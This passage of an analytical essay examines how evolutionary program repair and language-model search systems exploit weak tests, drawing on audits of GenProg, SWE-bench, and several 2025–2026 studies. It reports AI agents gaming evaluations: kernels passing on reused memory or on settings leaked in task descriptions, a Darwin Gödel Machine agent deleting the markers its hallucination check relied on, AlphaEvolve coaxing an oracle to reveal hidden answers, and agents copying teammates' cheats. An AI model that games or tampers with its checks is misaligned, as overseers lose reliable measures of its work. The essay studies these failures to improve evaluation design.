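This favours patches that remove something, such as a feature that no test protects. But GenProg can also copy a whole loop or a call to a safer function in one edit, so a correct fix may be just as easy to find, because the difficulty depends on how many choices the search must make rather than how many lines change.

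Lenat had reached a similar conclusion from AM, the program he wrote before Eurisko. AM looked for mathematical concepts by altering small pieces of Lisp code. It did well at first because many useful concepts take only a line or two of Lisp. As its definitions grew to half a page, the same alterations produced useful concepts less often. Lenat wrote that "brevity is a key attribute in any kind of asemantic exploration," meaning exploration that changes symbols without regard to what they represent.

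Each extra symbol in an expression multiplies the number of tries needed to find it, just as each extra move does for an agent exploring at random. Lenat later broke Eurisko's rules into smaller pieces, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and random-looking changes began to produce useful rules again.

He also reported that when Eurisko designed three-dimensional computer chips, about one in 500 plausible candidates was a useful device. He thought the task would have been beyond the computers of the 1980s if the rate had been one in a billion. The candidates came from rules that already favoured promising designs, so the rate for blind changes would have been lower.

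### When only one test fails

Evolution is supposed to do better than random guessing by keeping partial improvements and building on them, which requires a score that reflects those improvements. Suppose a program passes ten tests and fails one, and the repair needs two edits. A candidate with only the first edit still passes ten and fails one, so selection can't favour it over the original, though it can discard candidates that break something.

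Most of the 105 defects had only one failing test. Qi, Long and colleagues point out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) that the score then gives "no smooth gradient", and that genetic search can easily turn into random search. Without that gradient, the search mostly finds programs that pass after a single step, whether they are repairs or exploits.

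Qi, Mao and colleagues built RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's genetic search with random search, to test whether random edits are enough. They ran it on 24 bugs in seven programs. In 23 of the 24 cases, RSRepair needed fewer trial patches than GenProg, and fewer test runs. GenProg had already repaired all 24 bugs, so the comparison leaves out the bugs that were hardest for it, where selection might have helped more.

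There is some evidence that crossover, which combines edits from two candidates, helps somewhat on harder repairs, even with a score this coarse. Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest looked at programs whose repairs still contained several edits after the clean-up. GenProg succeeded in 54.4% of runs without crossover and 65.2% with the best kind of crossover. Successful runs needed more evaluations with crossover (118 instead of 82), possibly because they included harder bugs.

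Evolution can do much better than random search when the score has many levels. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares methods of finding codes that protect quantum computers from errors. The score measured how much information the codes could hold, but not how many errors they could correct. A genetic algorithm reached 1,037 on average, while random search with an equal budget reached 299. The genetic algorithm also used a more structured description of the codes, so the difference can't be attributed to selection alone.

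Qi, Mao and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing an optimisation method compare it with random search, but many developers still don't. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve code or configurations for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) made such comparisons for language models that write programs, and in every setting at least one simple sampling method matched or beat the evolutionary system.

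### Random edits that do no harm

A program can pass its tests after a random edit without exploiting anything. In *Software mutational robustness* (2013), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made single random changes to 22 programs that already passed their tests, copying, deleting or swapping statements or instructions. On average, 36.8% of the changed programs still passed every test. The researchers call changes that leave a program passing neutral mutations.

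To avoid inflating this figure, they changed only code that the tests executed, and counted versions that compiled to identical code only once. Better tests did not eliminate neutral mutations. About 27% of changes were still neutral in four sorting programs whose tests covered all their code.

The researchers reviewed 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces or line breaks they printed, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did redundant work. In mutation testing, most of these versions would count as signs of a gap in the tests, but a test that rejected them would reject programs that sort correctly.

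Schulte and colleagues concluded that neutral variants often still do the program's job. The evidence for this is strong for bubble sort but weaker for large programs. In their sample, 90.4% of assembly-level changes to the image library tiff were neutral, but the ten tests used covered only 15% of its statements, so it is hard to know how many of those versions still worked.

They also gave bubble sort a deliberately poor test, which required only that the program compile and run without crashing. Of the random edits, 84.8% passed this test, compared with about 27% for the proper tests. So about 58% of random edits produced a program that passed the poor test but would have failed the proper ones, which gives a search a better than even chance of finding an exploit on its first try.

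Neutral changes can also remove bugs. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs, hid the tests that would reveal them, and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program. In eight programs, at least one variant passed a hidden test. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), the preprint of the same study, reports that only 3% of these repairs changed the line containing the bug. The rest avoided the bug or compensated for it elsewhere. If one neutral variant in 5,000 helps, and roughly a third of random edits are neutral, a search would find such a repair about once in 14,000 edits, and a run of 400 edits would have about a 3% chance of finding one.

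### Edits that have to arrive together

These searches can find an exploit that needs a single edit, but the odds fall quickly if it needs several at once. With GenProg's average weights, one particular deletion had a 1 in 330 chance. Two particular deletions in the same candidate, in either order, have a chance of about 1 in 54,000, and three have a chance of about 1 in 6 million. In 400 independent tries, the search would find the pair 0.7% of the time and all three 0.007% of the time.

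If each deletion raised the score by itself, selection could keep the first while the search continued for the second. Finding all three, in any order, would then take about 600 tries on average rather than millions. Evolution's main advantage is that it can keep partial progress like this, which a single pass-or-fail test prevents.

Neutral mutations partly offset the low odds of finding both deletions at once. If each deletion is harmless by itself, candidates can carry one for several generations until the other arrives. A candidate with ten edits contains 45 pairs, so its chance of including the right one is about 1 in 1,200, provided the other eight edits do no damage. If three specific edits are needed, the chance is still only about 1 in 50,000. If one of the required edits breaks the program until the others arrive, selection removes candidates carrying it before they can acquire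 the rest.

A candidate that copied the stored answers into its own output would usually need several edits to open the right file, read it and print what it found, and none of these steps would improve its score alone. Deleting the file, by contrast, could take just one misdirected call. The need for several edits also makes genuine repairs harder. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues found that GenProg was somewhat less likely to repair a defect if the human fix had touched more files.

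## How often it happens, from anecdotes to audits

The odds of finding an exploit depend on how common exploits are. The stories about the empty sorter, the deleted answers and the crashed opponents are good evidence that exploits happen, but to learn how often, someone has to count them across a whole set of results.

### Ninety stories

Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes by writing to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 of them, from more than 50 researchers, as a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen story became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand and their sources are named.

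That makes it hard to doubt that the events occurred in many laboratories with unrelated software. The details are less certain. Lehman and colleagues call the collection fact-checked, but its accounts of the deleted answer files and the aircraft brakes differ from what the same researchers wrote elsewhere.

The collection can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody counted the uneventful runs. Its 90 stories would mean one in a hundred if the laboratories had run 9,000 experiments between them, but one in ten thousand if they had run 900,000. The stories also aren't all exploits, since two of the collection's four categories are about solutions that were better than expected or that resembled biology.

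Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common in their field. They also argue that most cases go unreported, because papers usually describe the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. Some evidence supports this. Feldt's 1998 paper on aircraft brakes leaves out the fault that his early programs exploited, and the 2010 paper on assembly repair leaves out the deleted files. But the same habit also leaves out searches that found nothing, which should be counted when estimating how often surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, which would at least produce a number, though one based on self-reports.

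A survey would still miss the exploits that nobody noticed. Feldt grew suspicious because his programs scored too well too early. A false success with a believable score raises no such suspicion and gets published as a real one. GenProg's best-known results contained hundreds of these false successes.

### Rechecking GenProg's patches

In 2012 the GenProg team reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Three years later, Qi and colleagues re-examined GenProg's published patches, along with those of two related systems, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair uses random search, while AE makes no random choices and returns one patch per defect.

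They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in the original test suite and compared its output with the correct output. They counted a patch as plausible if every output was correct, then studied each plausible patch in context to decide whether it fixed the defect.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
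| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |

For 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, no reported patch gave correct output even on the inputs that the search itself had used.

Anyone can check the verdicts of "incorrect", because Qi and colleagues supplied a test that each wrong patch fails. GenProg's own team, rather than Qi and colleagues, had assembled the defects as a large and unbiased sample. However, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did, not bugs, and a correct patch had to reproduce the change.

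Most of the implausible patches came from two programs. In libtiff, an image library, the cause was what Qi and colleagues call a weak proxy, an acceptance test that checks something easier than correct output. Of libtiff's 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program exited with code 0. GenProg's team apparently inherited these scripts from libtiff's developers. Of 155 patches, the scripts accepted 137 that gave wrong output on at least one test.

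For PHP, the fault was in the test harness. The PHP developers' test script is itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP being tested. The harness also counted crashes as passes, the mistake Weimer had described in his keynote. Qi and colleagues print the line of code responsible. A patch could be accepted by passing the test, by crashing the script, or by making the script exit with 0 after a failed test. Of the 167 PHP patches, 138 were implausible.

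### Bad measurements and real loopholes

GenProg's 414 patches therefore fall into three groups:

- 304 gave wrong output on the test inputs (73%).
- 105 gave correct output on the test inputs but were wrong elsewhere (25%).
- 5 were correct (1%).

The 304 implausible patches are mainly evidence of faulty measurement. The researchers published their results believing that their tests had checked the output. The 105 plausible but wrong patches passed tests that worked as intended.

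The search could not tell these apart because it received a perfect score either way. Both count as loopholes in the sense used here, but they shouldn't carry the same weight in an estimate of how often loopholes occur. The 137 bad libtiff patches all come from one habit in writing test scripts, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to 137 separate discoveries. An exit code is also very easy to satisfy, as the random edits to bubble sort showed.

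The plausible patches better show what happens when the tests work as intended. Of these 110 patches, 105 (95%) were wrong. GenProg often produced several patches for the same defect, so the patches aren't independent. Of the 18 defects with a plausible patch, 16 had no correct one.

### A repair tool that only deletes

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one "return" or "exit". This was often hard to see because the patch could look much more complicated. In a typical case, the failing test was the only test that used some feature, so GenProg made the test pass by removing the feature.

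Some of the damage was serious. Patches for one libtiff defect removed a check for overflowing numbers, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Patches for the compression program gzip broke ordinary decompression. Other changes were fairly harmless, such as patches that let the web server lighttpd start despite an unknown setting in its configuration file.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that only removes functionality. It can force an "if" statement to go one way, insert a "return", or delete a statement. It tries these changes in a fixed order at up to 500 suspicious places, which produced fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect in their results. It uses no population, crossover or fitness score.

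Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Two of Kali's three correct patches deleted an "if" statement, as the programs' developers had done, so deletion is sometimes the right repair.

The comparison isn't quite fair to GenProg. Kali ran with corrected tests, while GenProg's original searches stopped as soon as a patch passed the faulty ones. Some of those searches might have reached a plausible patch if they had continued. On the other hand, GenProg's users had to specify which source file to edit, while Kali searched the whole program.

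To see what GenProg could do with better tests, Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added the tests that had exposed the incorrect patches, and repeated every run that had produced one, using the same random seed. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After the team added a test for each of those defects, it produced none.

This differs from the case of the nullhttpd web server, where one more test led to a good repair. The outcomes probably differ because GenProg often had no good repair to find here. The search space of the newer tool SPR contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could construct only 3 of those 20. When the edits available to a search can't produce a correct program, closing a loophole makes the search find nothing instead of a wrong answer. Qi and colleagues also say that correct patches may have existed but that the search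 was too inefficient to reach them.

### Tests the search never saw

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) borrowed a precaution from machine learning: train on one set of examples and grade on another. They used IntroClass, the collection of student programs, which contains 998 buggy versions of six exercises. Each exercise has two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and the researchers produced the other mostly with KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to reach every branch of a model solution. A patch overfits if it passes all the tests used in the repair but fails some of the others.

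When GenProg repaired programs using the instructor's tests, its patches passed a median of 75% and a mean of 68.7% of the generated tests. Overfitting was considerably worse when GenProg used the generated tests for repair and the patches were checked against the instructor's tests.

One of those patches was for a student's program that finds the median of three numbers, which had failed one of the six generated tests. GenProg's patch made the program return the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests, with the inputs 2, 0 and 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number happens to be the median. Given 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returns 8, while the student's version correctly returned 6. The patch reduced the number of the instructor's seven tests that the program passes from six to five.

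The students overfitted too. While they worked, they could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves. On the generated tests, their final programs did about as well as GenProg's patches, with no statistically significant difference. A student's wrong final program may just be unfinished, so this doesn't mean that the students were gaming the grader. Similarly, when a GenProg patch fails a new test, the program is wrong, but the cause could be anything from a missing feature to a small mistake in a genuine repair.

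In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues checked patches for the same exercises more strictly. They wrote a formal specification for each exercise and used a bug-finding tool to search for inputs on which a patched program violated it. GenProg patched 281 of 1,143 faulty programs, but only 18 of the patches were correct, and eight of those corrected input or output text rather than the program's logic. An average of 68.7% of tests passed is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because one wrong answer makes a program incorrect. They also tried adding about 100 or 1,000 tests per exercise, but GenProg then reached the one-hour time limit on every program without producing a patch.

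Student exercises are tiny, so for *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (2020), Motwani, Soto and colleagues used 357 defects from five real Java projects. They tested Java versions of GenProg and RSRepair, along with Par and SimFix, which use patterns taken from human fixes. To grade the patches, they generated separate test suites, and these were good enough to use for 71 of the defects. The share of patches that passed every independent test ranged from 13.8% for Par to 46.1% for SimFix.

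Many patches did not improve the program. The broken programs passed 98.3% of the independent tests on average, while the patched ones passed about 96%. Even with GenProg's best patch for each defect, the program improved in 33.3% of cases, stayed the same in 42.5% and got worse in 24.2%. Larger test suites led to better patches, but the effect was extremely small.

The results for GenProg depend heavily on how one decides that a patch is good:

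| Study | Programs | Standard for a good patch | GenProg patches that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Large C programs | Analysis of each plausible patch, with a failing test for each wrong one | 5 of 110 (5%) |
| Zemín and colleagues | Student C programs | No violation of a formal specification found | 18 of 281 (6%) |
| Motwani and colleagues | Large Java programs | Passes every independent test | 24% |

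The programs and versions of GenProg also differ, so the spread can't be due to the standard alone. A finite test suite is the most lenient of the three standards, since a wrong program can pass it by luck.

Denominators also change when one paper cites another's figures. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) gives overfitting rates of 92% to 98% for the three systems that Qi and colleagues audited. Those rates match the share of all attempted defects that got no correct patch, which was 22 of 24 for RSRepair and 103 of 105 for GenProg. If the rates were calculated that way, they include 50 defects for which GenProg never reported a patch. Among plausible patches alone, 89% (AE) to 95% (GenProg) were wrong.

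### The GenProg authors' view

Some of this criticism came from one of GenProg's creators, Claire Le Goues, who co-authored both the student-program study and the Java study.

In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues call the usual way of judging a patch, comparing it with the developer's own fix, "likely overly restrictive". Their example is openldap, a directory server that attackers could disable with very large request tags. GenProg removed the faulty loop that checked those tags. This limited tags to 127, a limit the developers' fix did not impose. But openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

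*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed in their code from the developers' patches. A strict text comparison would have rejected all 45.

It does little to defend the 2012 results, however, because Qi and colleagues didn't require identical code, and they backed each verdict of "incorrect" with an input on which the patch behaves incorrectly. The retrospective doesn't discuss the exit-code problems.

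A second argument is that how good a patch must be depends on what it is for. GenProg's designers first imagined showing patches to programmers as suggestions. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved people's chances of fixing a bug, while overfitted ones reduced them by less. Even when no one can inspect a patch, they think deleting a feature may be acceptable if it closes a severe security hole. Qi and colleagues partly agree that patches can be useful as suggestions. Kali's patches often changed the same line or function as the developers' fix, so even a wrong deletion could help a programmer find the bug.

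### Figures for newer systems

Repair systems newer than GenProg still overfit. Much recent work uses SWE-bench, a benchmark on which systems based on language models write patches for real issues from Python projects. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an estimate that wrong patches inflate reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points on average. For a system that reports solving 50% of the issues, that would mean about one accepted patch in eight is wrong.

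This is far below 95%, but the two figures don't show a trend, because the programs, tests and standards of correctness all changed. Faulty measurement also persists. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark's validation skipped test files that the developers' fix had not modified, which made systems look significantly better than they were.

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) reports that overfitting patches account for 16.38% of the "hallucinations" observed in repairs by language models. That is a share of the errors, so we can't infer from it what share of accepted patches were wrong.

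Wu and colleagues examined 33 studies of patches and benchmarks but did not combine the results into one rate, because some studies count defects, others count patches, and some deliberately inspect patches that look suspicious. Overfitting is also still under-reported. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), machine-learning papers and company blog posts seldom mention it, while software engineers usually distinguish correct patches from ones that only pass the tests.

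### No count of tampering

None of these audits counts tampering in the strict sense. They examine the patches that a search returned, which may not include a candidate that deleted the answer files. A candidate that kills the search leaves no patch to examine. A patch that succeeded only because the answer files were missing looks like any other implausible patch when an auditor restores the files and reruns it. Libtiff and PHP account for 275 of GenProg's 304 implausible patches, and Qi and colleagues give no cause for the other 29.

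The PHP patches come closest to tampering with the evaluation, because the program under test also ran the script that judged it. A patch that made this script report success after a failed test would arguably have tampered with the evaluation, while one that crashed would have exploited the harness's misreading of the exit status. Qi and colleagues don't say how many of the 138 implausible patches did each.

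To count tampering, the harness would have to record whether the answer files, stored results or running processes changed during each candidate's run, including the runs of candidates that the search later discards.

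## What changes when a language model proposes the edits

GenProg has almost no chance of finding an exploit that takes ten coordinated edits, but a language model can write all ten at once. Several research groups now use language models for the mutation step and keep the rest of the evolutionary loop.

### Edits that depend on one another

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to edit programs. In each cycle, the system gives the model some of the better programs so far, along with advice from the user, and the model writes a changed version. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code and typically needs thousands of samples from a model. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved only 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples.

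With random edits, the small chances of the separate edits multiply. A language model writes each part of a change after reading the program and the parts it has already written, so its chance of making the edits e₁ to eₘ is

p = P(e₁ | c) × P(e₂ | c, e₁) × … × P(eₘ | c, e₁, …, eₘ₋₁)

where c is everything the model has read. Suppose a model begins a certain ten-statement change in one of 20 proposals and then gets each of the other nine statements right 95% of the time. It completes the change about once in 32 proposals. At GenProg's rate of 1 in 330 for a particular deletion, ten particular deletions in a fixed order would take about 10²⁵ tries.

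This helps the search find exploits as much as honest solutions. Suppose one proposal in five makes a program genuinely faster, and one in 20 only fools the timer. A search that stopped at the first apparent success, as GenProg does, would return an exploit 20% of the time. But a search for faster code usually continues and keeps the fastest candidate. Ten proposals have a 40% chance of including at least one exploit, and the search may keep it because a fake speedup can be much larger than any real one.

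The model can also read information that GenProg's search never received. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a second model summarises the error message when a candidate fails, and the first model reads the summary before trying again. During optimisation, the first model also sees up to five earlier programs that worked, ordered from slowest to fastest. This material helps it write correct code, but also contains information about the evaluation.

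### Exploits that a random edit could also find

Lange and colleagues work at Sakana AI, a Japanese company that had to withdraw claims about an earlier version of this system. That version, the AI CUDA Engineer, was announced in February 2025. It evolved CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Each kernel replaced an operation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and had to produce the same output. The search favoured the fastest kernels.

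Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster, but outside analysts could not confirm the speedup. Hackster.io's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana apologised, made the harness more robust and promised a revised paper. It had already discarded some early results because the kernels had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

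Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a popular benchmark for such kernels, lists a similar exploit among the common ones. The kernel does nothing, and the harness reads its output from reused memory. If PyTorch's correct answer is still there, the kernel passes with an extremely fast time.

A random edit could also find this loophole, since deleting the statement that does the calculation may be enough. The kernel resembles the sorter that returned an empty list, except that the output memory it leaves unchanged happens to contain the right answer. The harness can prevent this by overwriting the output memory before each test.

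Lange and colleagues later ran their new system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49x, though some of that drop may reflect real gains on the excluded tasks. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50x to 120x. The team's new harness checks each kernel from several starting states and measures its running time in several ways. But the search still timed candidates at only one input size, and the kernels for two simple operations lost speed at other sizes.

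An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) got a perfect score by removing part of its own code. The system evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit and run code. Each agent rewrites its own code to produce the next one, but the language model stays the same.

In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from inventing tool results. It sometimes wrote what looked like the output of a test it had never run. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks and could score up to 2.0, with the first point on each task given for imitating no tool calls.

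One agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. The researchers found that the second had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the detector found none and the check passed, just as the order check had passed on an empty list. Another agent that had made some real progress scored 1.67.

The agent had changed a record that its score depended on, much as Lenat's rule H59 added its name to other rules' discoveries. The system is more likely to choose high-scoring agents as parents, so selection favoured the tampering. GenProg could have made an equivalent edit by deleting the logging statements, because they were part of the program being evolved.

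The model may not have been trying to raise the score. Its comments in the code describe replacing text markers with a "structured format", which sounds like ordinary tidying, although its instructions prohibited changing the markers. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. Zhang and colleagues report that agents exploited the score more often when they could see that code, but give no rates. It would have been safer to put the logging outside the code that agents could edit.

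AlphaEvolve also exploited weak checks. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in some of their mathematical experiments, for example when the verifier tested a condition at a limited number of points instead of everywhere. To see how this can fail, consider the function

f(x) = 0.01 − |sin(10πx)|

A function can equal 0.01 at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but fall to −0.99 halfway between those points. A verifier that checks only those points would accept it as positive everywhere. An optimiser that adjusts numbers at random could find the same flaw, and a finer grid would narrow the gaps between points without removing them. A safe verifier needs a mathematical guarantee about the values between the points.

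### Exploits that depend on reading

Georgiev and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve write programs for a game of guessing hidden mathematical functions. A program earned 1,000 units for a correct guess. It could spend 1 unit to evaluate the function at a point or 10 to question an "oracle", a language model that knew the function and was told not to reveal it. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers used a very cheap model for the oracle.

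Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones worded their questions so that the oracle sometimes repeated the whole function, and the best programs optimised for making this happen quickly. The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This seemed to work better, although the cheap model still got many answers wrong.

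The hidden function was reference data, like GenProg's answer files. But a program could extract it only with a suitable English sentence, which randomly rearranging the program's statements would almost never produce.

In another game, AlphaEvolve used the same skill without cheating. It had to find a $110 prize by questioning three guards, also played by cheap language models. It soon found questions that would always locate the prize if the guards answered correctly, but these earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood them. AlphaEvolve identified the problem in its written reasoning and reworded the questions, which raised the average to $94 within a few attempts.

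Language models can also use what they read about the test settings. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked three leading models to write faster kernels for Apple's graphics processors. A new kernel replaced the current one only if it scored better on speed in the settings used for the search. Gallego then tested the final kernel on a setting the search had not used.

The models produced 53 kernels that beat the original by at least 5% in the search, and 16 of them failed to do so on the new setting. Gallego examined each failure:

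- Nine kernels had code tuned to the particular settings measured.
- Two gave wrong answers on the new setting.
- Three used strategies that suited the data in the search but not the new data.
- Two were real improvements, but the hardware was already close to its limit on the new setting.

That leaves 14 suspicious kernels, or 26% of the apparent successes. One used a fast method for size 32 and a very slow method for other sizes. It ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the search settings, but only 0.23 times as fast on the new setting.

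The Avida programs that stopped copying during Ofria's test had evolved to treat test inputs differently without a language model. A language model can also use information leaked in a task description, which a random search doesn't read. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the setting reserved for the final test, and models wrote special code for that setting in four kernels, which then passed. When Gallego removed the information and ran the searches again, all four special branches disappeared. For one task, the speed on the final test fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

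The models also read the rules, but this didn't always prevent gaming. One task description prohibited building the value of a setting into the kernel in advance. The winning kernel read the value when it ran, as the rule required, but then used special code if the value matched the one in the benchmark.

Public evaluation code gives a proposer even more information to exploit. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, found submissions to live programming competitions with public evaluation code that manipulated the timer or reported physically impossible speeds. They added KernelGuard, software that screens submissions for such exploits. Random edits produced GenProg's sleeping programs, which got past a processor-time limit, whereas an agent that can read the timing code can look for a weakness in it.

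| Behaviour | Part of the evaluation | Kind | Could a random edit do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel does nothing, and the right answer is still in memory | Reference data | Loophole | Yes |
| An agent stops recording the markers used to detect invented tool results | Harness and credit record | Selected tampering | Yes |
| A function is negative between the points tested | Check | Loophole | Yes |
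| A kernel is fast only on the settings measured | Check | Loophole | Yes, as in Avida |
| A question makes the oracle reveal its function | Reference data | Loophole | Practically never |
| A kernel has special code for a setting revealed in the task description | Check | Loophole | Only by luck |

### How feedback inflates a score

Even feedback that only says which of two candidates is better can inflate a score. Gallego gives a limit on this inflation that applies to every proposer:

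r = B × √(((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

Here k is the number of bits of feedback, N is the number of randomly drawn test settings, and B is the range of possible scores. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than r. The proof uses the fact that k yes-or-no answers can lead a search to at most about 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates. The more candidates the search could reach, the more chance might inflate the best measured score.

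For a search with ten rounds, one bit of feedback per round, three test settings and β = 0.05, the limit is 1.33B, which is wider than the range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Reducing the limit to 0.1B would require about 530 test settings. If the harness returned detailed timings, as Gallego's did, that number would be about 67,000.

The formula doesn't include the proposer's ability, so the same limit applies to random edits. A language model will probably get closer to that limit, because it can use details that aren't available to GenProg's search. The formula also assumes that the test settings are a random sample, but benchmark designers often choose a few by hand.

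*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested three leading models. The share of optimisations that improved the visible score without improving results on separate tasks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This broad measure may include ordinary overfitting. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some kernel experiments but increased it in other settings.

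### Do more capable models exploit more?

Answering this would require comparing weak and strong models on a fixed evaluator. Gallego kept the evaluator fixed but tested three models that were all among the strongest available at the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each produced six of the 16 failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced four. All six of GPT-5.5's failures came from code tuned to the measured settings, compared with two of Opus's and one of Gemini's.

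These numbers are too small to rank the models. Each model normally had one search per task, and Gallego says the experiment is "not an exhaustive model comparison". When Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches, one produced a different exploit with almost the same loss of speed, and another did not reproduce its earlier apparent success.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one, but measured solution quality, not the number of exploits. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. On a harder one, it never found the most elaborate constructions. A stronger model might likewise find elaborate exploits that a weaker one misses, but it would also find more legitimate solutions, so the share of exploits could rise or fall.

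*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three coding agents on the same benchmark and found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but not by Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent combines a model with its own tools and instructions, so the model may not explain the difference. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may also have had chances to learn reward-hacking strategies during training.

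### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

A language model that can write an exploit may still not do so. The rules and other agents' work are part of c in the formula above, so they can change how often the model cheats. GenProg, by contrast, is equally likely to make an edit whether or not anyone has prohibited it.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with programming problems that each contained one faulty test. Every correct program failed that test, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions prohibited special code for test inputs and told agents to stop and report the fault if they couldn't complete the task.

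Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When its agents worked in teams and could see one another's submissions, 94% of those who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

This may be partly because the teammate's code showed them how to cheat. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Permission also seems to matter. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was still visible.

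Agents also cheated without seeing an example. Of 68 agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. The comparison is imperfect because the first group worked alone and the second in teams. Still, many of these agents could evidently work out a cheat themselves, and one sentence about acceptance made them much more likely to use it.

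Rejecting a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A candidate that GenProg discards has no descendants, but a rejected program in a shared record can still influence any agent that reads it.

The results for other models do not suggest that cheating simply increases with ability. After one accepted cheat, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so it clearly understood the problem. Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

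Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the 94% figure is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in practice. The rate also depended heavily on the problem. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, where no submission was marked as accepted, cheating reached 30% on one problem. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

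## What the cases prove about weak and strong optimisers

GenProg has no understanding of tests, yet it passed many faulty ones. Several writers treat failures like this as a warning about far more capable systems. Put together, their argument runs:

1. Weak search, which has a small budget, makes random or local changes and has no model of the evaluation, found faults that the evaluation's authors had missed.
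2. Stronger search covers more possibilities.
3. So people who evaluate stronger systems should design the evaluation as if an adversary were looking for its faults.

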